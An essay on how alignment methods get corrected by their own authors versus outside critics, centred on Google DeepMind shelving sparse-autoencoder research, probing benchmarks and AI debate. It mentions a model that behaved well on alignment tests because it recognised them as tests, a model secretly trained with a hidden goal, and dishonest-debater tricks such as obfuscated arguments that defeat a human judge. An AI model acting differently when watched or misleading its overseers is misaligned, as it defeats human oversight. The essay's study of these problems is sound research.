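# Self-correction by a method's proponents and correction by outside critics in alignment research

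## What counts as a correction, and who counts as a proponent or an outsider

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Much of the field's work produces methods, such as ways to train a model to stop deceiving people or to read what is going on inside it. Some of these methods turn out weaker than the researchers who introduced them had claimed. Sometimes those researchers point this out themselves and sometimes people with no stake in the method do, which raises the question of whether it matters who makes the correction.

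Until recently the question concerned only people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If an AI system can propose a method and report that it works, someone also has to notice when it doesn't, and it is far from obvious that the same system can do so.

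### Why alignment claims are hard to check

Alignment researchers often lack a ground truth, a known right answer against which to score a result. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems because public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). They contrasted these with problems such as scalable oversight (supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge) and getting a model to reveal what it knows. On those problems, a flawed method can pass because the human judge is also wrong. In its announcement of the same work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", as opposed to measuring particular failures.

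The problem is clear in interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to explain a model's internal workings. Readers need a few of its terms to follow the best-documented corrections. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely represents a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Such combinations let a model represent millions of concepts with tens of thousands of neurons, far too many for people to map by hand.

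A linear probe takes little compute and looks for one concept at a time. The researcher collects texts that have some property, such as containing a harmful request, and texts that lack it, records the activations x for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive when the property is present. This works only for properties that somebody thought to look for and could label.

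A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained without labels to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of units, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then to rebuild the original from that list. In the standard early version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|, where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, zᵢ is the activity of unit i, and λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. Researchers hoped that each unit, or latent, would match a concept that a person would recognise, without anyone having to name it first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million latents.

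Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so developers mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by proxies, such as how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial data whose true features they chose themselves. The SAEs recovered 9% of those features, which is a poor result, though artificial data may not resemble what goes on in a language model.

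The other way around the problem is a baseline, a simpler method that the researcher runs on the same task for comparison. The result depends heavily on how good the baseline is. Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describe a test in which SAE-based probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When they let the SAE probes use every token (word or word fragment) of a text instead of only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use every token. If they had stopped before building that baseline, they would have overstated the advantage of SAEs, even though every number they reported was correct.

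### The forms a correction takes

Scientific journals have narrow rules for corrections. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks for a correction when a paper contains "errors of fact that should have been recognized at the time of publication", and adds that "matters of debate and evolving science and methods are not errors". The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, sorts errors by severity. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, it calls for a corrigendum when a small error leaves the conclusions standing, and for retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable.

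These rules suit calculation errors but miss most of what goes wrong with alignment methods. A method can turn out to do nothing that a simpler one could not, even if every number in the original paper is right. The field therefore needs a wider definition, in which a correction is a public statement that a research claim was wrong, too broad, or not worth the priority it had been given. Corrections take four forms.

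- A retraction takes back the whole claim. OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts over a sign error, less than a day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
- An erratum repairs a detail and leaves the main finding in place. One group studying small language models found that a bug in its own matrix code had distorted a diagram, and printed the corrected diagram beside the old one.
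- A narrowing keeps the claim but shrinks it. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had tried to train a text generator never to describe injuries, and its follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* by dmz (2022), reported that the system fell well short of that.
- A team can also lower a research direction's priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that they were putting fundamental SAE research aside for the moment after SAEs did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful requests.

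The DeepMind announcement would not count as a correction under the medical editors' rule, because it concerns evolving methods. But it probably matters more to other researchers than most errata do, because it bears on what they should work on over the next year.

Some withdrawals do not correct an error. In February 2026 the preprint server Research Square withdrew *Alignment-Induced Flattening in Large Language Models* (2026) because its title page listed a language model as an author, though nobody had shown the findings to be wrong.

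A negative result, in which a method fails to do what people expected or fails to beat a simpler one, is also not a correction until somebody publishes it and connects it to the claim it undermines. Kantamneni and colleagues said they knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, even though researchers had worked heavily on the technique for more than a year. Perhaps few people had tried, or perhaps several had tried, failed and moved on to something else. In the second case, the published record made SAEs look more useful than they were, and no journal rule would have caught the problem.

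Fanelli, Ioannidis and Goodman complained in a 2018 paper that even where journals have a correction procedure, the people involved have little reason to use it. They proposed adding five new kinds of amendment to the existing ones. EASE's *A new taxonomy of retractions and corrections* (2018) summarises their paper. Much alignment research never reaches a journal. The DeepMind team, for example, published its change of mind as a set of informal "snippets" that it did not consider a good fit for a paper. A blog post is quick to write, which helps, but it is optional and leaves no notice on the earlier papers for later readers.

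### Finding, admitting, changing course

Every correction involves finding a fault, admitting it, and changing course. When the fault is a sign error in a company's own manuscripts, admitting it and withdrawing the work are nearly the same act. In a research programme, the three acts can happen months apart, and different people can perform them.

An outside critic can find a fault in a method but cannot concede it on the proponents' behalf or move their staff to other work. A fault may therefore be on record for years without the proponents conceding it. A team may also stop believing in a method and drop it without telling anyone, which saves the team further wasted effort but doesn't help anyone else. The time a correction took can therefore mean the time until someone found the fault, until the proponents conceded it, or until they stopped working on the method.

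Each team also decides for itself whether to change course. In December 2025, well after the DeepMind announcement, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), which used SAEs to trace the causes of bad model behaviour. This did not contradict the evidence, since Smith and colleagues had said they would keep SAEs in their toolkit and were still excited about using them to debug mysterious failures. But it is too simple to say that the field corrected itself about SAEs.

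### Proponents, outside critics and the people in between

A proponent is a person, team or AI system that developed or promoted the method being corrected. An outside critic is someone who tests a method but didn't build it and doesn't depend on its success. Both labels describe a person's relation to a particular claim, so the same researcher can be a proponent in one case and an outside critic in another.

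Many cases are easy to classify. The Google DeepMind interpretability team is clearly a proponent of SAEs, because in an earlier progress update it named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested several published techniques for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal workings. They found that many models did not improve and that some got worse. They count as outside critics because they worked at two universities, a non-profit institute and a start-up, and nothing in their paper depended on steering working well.

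*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is much harder to place. Judged by its contents, it is thorough outside criticism. Kantamneni and colleagues gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a simple classifier to them. As baselines, they used five ordinary methods on the raw activations.

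They then simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on a validation set (data held back for choosing between methods). They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's results on fresh test data. With plentiful data, the practitioner chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes also did not help when data was scarce or imbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

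The list of authors complicates this. Kantamneni, Engels and Max Tegmark were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, belonged to the Google DeepMind team, and Kantamneni and Engels did the work under Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. That team had publicly released the SAEs they tested on Gemma, which used a design Rajamanoharan had helped to introduce. The two lead authors were not neutral either, and wrote afterwards, "We really wanted SAEs to win!"

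Wanting a method to succeed is different from depending on it, and in this case the hope seems to have done little harm. Kantamneni and Engels at one point believed that only SAE probes could reveal misleading patterns in a dataset. Nanda, who perhaps had the most invested in SAEs of anyone in the group, suggested a sanity check with ordinary probes, which also found the patterns. That removed one of the last apparent advantages of SAEs.

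The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is best described as mixed. When Smith and colleagues explained why they had lowered the priority of SAE research, they cited their own experiments and "parallel external work", which appears to include this paper. The two sets of experiments were separate, with different tasks and different data. The judgement about what they meant was not fully separate, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda signed both documents, so treating the two as independent verdicts would count their opinions twice.

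The researchers are also proponents of their own negative finding. In a comment on the post announcing it, a reader objected that the researchers had probed the same layer on every task. This could have handicapped even a perfect SAE, the reader argued, because a concept may be represented cleanly at one layer and diffusely at another. A reply called this a "fair point" but expressed doubt that it would make a big difference.

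A separate team in the same laboratory meets half of the definition of an outsider, because it did not build the method. Whether it meets the other half, not depending on the method's success, varies by laboratory. If both teams answer to the same managers, and the company has told the public that the method makes its products safe, then the second team depends on the method's success, whatever its members privately think, and is an insider. Its fresh view of the method is still useful, but a reader outside the company cannot easily tell how free the team was to publish a bad result.

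A former collaborator's job no longer depends on the method's success, but they may still share credit for it or may have left on bad terms. Nanda, a mild example, worked on interpretability at Anthropic in 2021, two years before researchers there helped popularise SAEs. By the time of the critical papers, he was at a competitor with its own SAE programme. Former colleagues know the method's weak points, and they are best treated as critics who should disclose what they used to work on.

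The last difficult case is a critic who proposes a rival method. Such a critic fully meets the definition of an outsider, since they have no obligation to hope that the other method works, and they gain if it fails. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that the penalty term in standard SAEs, the λ·Σ|zᵢ| above, reduces the activity of units that ought to be strongly active, and they proposed a new design to fix this. The fault was worth finding, and people with a replacement ready have every reason to look hard for faults like it.

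Proponents who propose a replacement for a flawed method have less reason to ask whether the whole family of methods is useful, because the answer might count against the replacement too. Gated SAEs improved the trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction, which is a proxy for usefulness. When Kantamneni and Engels later tested whether newer SAE designs made better probes, they found gains that were marginal at best and not statistically significant. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored both the Gated SAE paper and the probing paper.

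## A team reports against its own method: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs before it put fundamental SAE research aside in March 2025. In an earlier update, the team described trying other groups' training techniques, using language models to label latents, and replacing half of the SAE with a slower algorithm to test how well that half was working.

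In July 2024 members of the team introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each unit a threshold, sets activity below it to zero and leaves activity above it unchanged. The training penalty counts the active units, whereas the older penalty added up their activity and so weakened units that should have been strong. The team then trained more than 400 of these SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models and released them for free as Gemma Scope. The training took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

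### A test that SAEs ought to pass

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with a problem as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that simpler tools do not. They looked for a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that seemed likely to favour SAEs, their own method.

The team settled on detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe that can use every number in a model's activations (a dense probe) may rely on accidental features of its training examples, while a probe that can use only a few SAE latents is less able to do so. The team expected that if the latents matched real concepts, such a probe would pick out the relevant ones and keep working when the prompts changed.

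The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection of such prompts, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The out-of-distribution set used different source datasets, jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

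The team scored its probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing earns 0.5, and a probe that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one earns 1.0. AUROC doesn't require choosing a score threshold for triggering an alarm, which makes probes easier to compare but can hide problems that appear when someone has to set one.

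| | Training set | Held-out set, same kind of data | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a dense linear probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Score lost by probing the original SAEs' reconstructions | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Score lost after fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe was almost perfect everywhere. A probe on the single best SAE latent could not even fit the training set. Probes on several latents (k-sparse probes, where k is the number of latents) fit it and passed the held-out test on similar data, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the opposite. The post is slightly inconsistent about how many latents the probes needed. Its summary gives about 20, but in the results section five or more nearly close the gap. The published text is less polished than a journal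 paper and still contains two notes marked "TODO".

The team tried to give SAEs a fair test. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had never trained on real chat replies, so the team trained some new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones by continuing their training on that data. Both approaches helped, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe, so a critic who tested only the public SAEs would have reported a larger failure. The team then tried resetting some of the latents and adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data, but neither made a significant difference.

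The lower rows of the table come from a different experiment, which I think is more telling. The team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on how many latents could contribute. On familiar data, the probe scored almost as well as one trained on the raw activations. Out of distribution, its score was 0.048 lower because the SAEs had lost information needed for the task. It ranked roughly one pair in twenty the wrong way round, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the raw activations.

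Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why the sparse probes had failed, but guessed at a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example of a badly learned concept in their own experiments. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

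SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. When the team looked at which latents best separated its harmful prompts from its harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless Alpaca prompts included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by learning punctuation, and the team doubted that it would have noticed this using linear probes alone. It cleaned the data before running the main comparison. Smith and colleagues admitted that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", because the linear probes also benefited from the cleaning.

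Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Both teams noticed the flaw by looking at SAE latents, but only Kantamneni and colleagues then checked that an ordinary probe would have led them to it.

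### How much of the evidence came from outside

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They pointed to three other projects in which SAEs had done badly. One was the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used 113 classification tasks. The other two were on steering and unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

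In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge, they kept only the questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, about 13.5% of the total. They then changed the values of latents that responded to biology. Setting a latent to zero had no effect, so they had to force it to a negative value. In one case, when they set a latent for natural selection and adaptation to around −20, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one with more than 99% confidence.

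With ten or more latents, the method removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing technique that retrains some of the model's weights. It harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but harmed its predictions of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE-based unlearning would not succeed unless either the SAEs or the way of intervening on them changed substantially.

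In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering by trying to make Gemma models work each of 500 concepts into their answers. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any of them is low. Simply telling the model to mention the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights, scored 0.615, and SAEs scored 0.165.

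SAEs also lagged at detecting concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.695 against 0.940 for a linear probe. Wu and colleagues had used automatically written descriptions to decide which latent represented which concept. When they used labelled examples instead, the detection score rose to 0.917. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions, which they also blamed for much of the poor performance overall. Choosing latents that detected concepts better did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157.

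Like the probing paper, the unlearning paper had ties to the team, because its last author, Arthur Conmy, also signed the March post. *AxBench* came mostly from Stanford, and its authors thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents. They also had a stake in the comparison, because the paper introduces their own steering method, which easily beat SAEs.

All three projects also relied at least partly on Gemma Scope. The team deserves credit for giving its SAEs away, which made this criticism easier to produce, but any peculiarity in them could have affected all three results. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their core experiments with SAEs of a different design on Meta's Llama 3.1. Smith and colleagues could also cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

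Despite these results, the team said it did not think SAEs were "useless", and it warned against confidently extrapolating from its results to every out-of-distribution setting. It found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", and left open a return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. It suggested that the wider field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but labelled this as speculation. It stated firmly that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon. I think the evidence supported that, because a method about to transform the field should have clearly won at least one of these comparisons.

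### Did the experiment test SAEs at all?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who had built methods on SAEs himself, was grateful for the experiment but disputed its meaning. He argued with Nanda on X and copied the exchange into the comments under the post. Nanda had written that people originally hoped SAEs would decompose activations completely and crisply into concepts, and that such a decomposition "should have worked better" in the probing test.

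Marks replied that this does not follow. Even if an SAE completely split a model's activations into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a probe that used everything. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought the case for that idea had always been rather weak, and that its failure counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

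Nanda answered that the probing result was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed several practical tests and shown defects such as missing concepts, and their few successes seemed niche. He still thought the result mattered, because people care about detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but a large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. He also conceded that his team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved, and that the choice of tasks "could be substantially better".

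Marks made concessions too. He accepted the defects of SAEs as fair evidence against them and listed cases in which simple methods had caught up with SAE-based ones, including two from his own research. In one project, researchers had used SAEs to help find a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, but an ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well. In the other, he had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting the gendered words also worked well. He concluded that tasks where interpretability beats simple methods were rarer than he had believed. Conmy, who joined in, mostly agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

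I think Marks was right on the narrow point, and Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded it when they wrote that in hindsight they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. But his objection does not apply to the experiment on rebuilt activations, because it assumes an SAE that misses nothing, and the real SAEs missed something that a linear probe could use.

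Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, but used OpenAI's o1 model to choose the latents. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the change of distribution had lowered it.

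A reader raised a different problem in the comments. People decide which prompts a dataset labels as harmful, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. If the model's notion of harm is slightly different, an SAE that captured it accurately would therefore lose to a probe trained on the human labels. The reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would have been a better test of whether SAEs explain models, but a less informative test of whether they help a company catch dangerous prompts, which the team had set out to learn.

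### What the team did next

In early December 2025, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on concrete tasks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

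In March the team had said that SAEs did worse than hoped. In the December post it went further, saying that it had made "significant tactical errors" in how it studied them. For most of 2024 it had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how much error would make an SAE useless. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned far more once it started testing SAEs on practical tasks.

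It added a recent example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it could tell they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple technique. In a footnote, the DeepMind team said a year earlier it would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make such steering easier.

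Another footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites evidence in favour of SAEs. Nguyen and colleagues found them better than the alternatives at spotting personal information in text, although they did worse when all the text was in English. The team still rated SAEs highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. In the comments, one long-standing sceptic of the field thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly", then called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

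In the same month the team released hundreds more SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) dates the release to December 2025, though the technical paper is dated September. The new collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research remains a low priority and says the team hopes others will find the tools useful.

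The March post had recommended much of what went into the release, so the two are more consistent than they appear. The new SAEs include versions fine-tuned for chat models, as the post advised. The team trained the SAEs with an extra penalty on latents that fire too often, having tested a similar penalty in the March post, and used Matryoshka training, which the post had singled out as promising. The team had stopped trying to prove that SAEs were the future of the field but continued to supply them as tools. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page uses less guarded language, describing SAEs as "microscopes", a word that suggests a more faithful picture than the team's own experiments support.

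### Whether the correction held

The team's change of priorities lasted at least until that release, but other researchers did not obviously follow it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Researchers kept using SAEs even for unlearning, where the early results were poor, in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Some of this work fits the March advice, which encouraged people to use SAEs for exploration and to fix their known faults. Still, the continued work suggests that admitting a mistake can change a team's own priorities without changing those of other researchers.

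The central finding, that SAEs lose information a linear classifier can use, has held up well. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar gap on images. A linear classifier on the original representation scored about 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, while the best combinations of SAE latents reached 0.897. The comparison favored the linear classifier, which had more help from labels. Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt, arguing that good scores for SAEs mean little unless versions with random, frozen parts score clearly worse.

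The most direct challenge concerns steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that SAEs had scored poorly on *AxBench* because their latents were poorly described. They matched latents to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. SAEs then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as a plain prompt.

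This corrects a result that the DeepMind team had relied on, but the correction is smaller than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not rerun LoRA on their own, simpler labels. Prompting improved when they switched to those labels, so LoRA might have improved as well. Their method also needs labelled data, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they did not. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

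The March post's praise for linear probes is the part that has held up worst. The team called them "really good and cheap", and later work at first agreed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a linear direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each kind are enough to find it. Practical interest has grown too. The reference list of *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) includes a paper on building production-ready probes for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

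But *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* also shows that AUROC can overstate how well a detector works. One safety classifier already in use had an AUROC of 0.94, yet caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can also fail badly when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and that researchers should find better ways to compute sparse codes rather than abandon them for probes.

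In October 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested harmful-request probes on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and lost much of their earlier advantage over looking only at the words. The DeepMind team had included harmless prompts of this kind in its own test, and its probe had ranked them almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. That score may be accurate for that data, but a company that installed such a probe because of it could block a third of its users' harmless questions that sound harmful.

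## Other corrections made by a method's own authors

Other alignment research teams had reported faults in their own work before Google DeepMind's interpretability team did, and such reports date back to at least 2020. They covered anything from a bug in a training script to a whole research programme that its leaders had lost faith in.

### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for them to check. Two AI systems, both trained to win, argue over a question in short, alternating statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole question, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025)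 gives the example of a system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects to one function, then to one library call inside that function, until the two are arguing about which version of the library the program uses, and the judge can look that up.

The proposal included a proof that, through debate, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but Barnes and Christiano explained in *Debate update* that they had hoped for something nearly as good, where debaters would explore small parts of an enormous argument and the judge could then trust the whole.

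Christiano, who had co-written the original proposal, tested it in experiments that he and Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020. People played the debaters and argued about physics problems. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant, so the researchers let opponents cross-examine a teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate. Counting wins also rewarded overconfidence. If an honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time, so the researchers switched to a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

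Barnes and Christiano could not stop one trick, which they called the obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a fatal error that both debaters know exists but neither can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors.

1. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. As support, it picks a number X and makes two smaller claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X.
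2. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number.
3. The honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves, and so on.
4. The debate ends at a range small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

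The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. But the dishonest debater can object that some step in it must be wrong, though it can't say which. The judge has two long arguments and two vague complaints, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring. Their example from formal logic is more general. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A, about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using a new statement each time, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at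 random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano said they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they had studied. The evidence for this claim was weaker than the reasoning behind it. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaw, the reply was "Not systematically".

Barnes and Christiano conceded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, they wrote, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full, in which case the debaters might as well write out the whole argument. They also acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years before. Their contribution was to show that it came up in ordinary debates between people, where a dishonest debater could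 create it more or less at will.

### Repairs to debate, and a correction to the repair

The main attempt at a repair came in June 2025, and Irving was again a co-author. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the first debater (the prover) still breaks a claim into smaller ones. The second (the estimator) assigns each a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. It earns a reward in proportion to the error, but only if it got the direction right.

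Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same with that claim, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in general, an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can compete with it.

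This puts honest provers at a disadvantage, because an estimator can also cast a little doubt on every step of a correct argument. The protocol therefore guarantees a win only for stable arguments. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. The worst case is a long proof in which every step must hold, since ρ is then as large as the number of steps. The guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, this is 1/4,096, which seems like a weak training signal.

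When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. Rejecting them is safe but leaves much of the original problem in place. Barnes made this point in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that announced the work. She admired the technical achievement but did not think it solved the examples in her own report, and she found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

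That version also corrects a more serious mistake. According to a footnote, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the probability of each claim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error. None of the three co-wrote the 2025 preprint, but all are now listed as authors, so a reader who saw only the current paper would count this outside correction as a self-correction.

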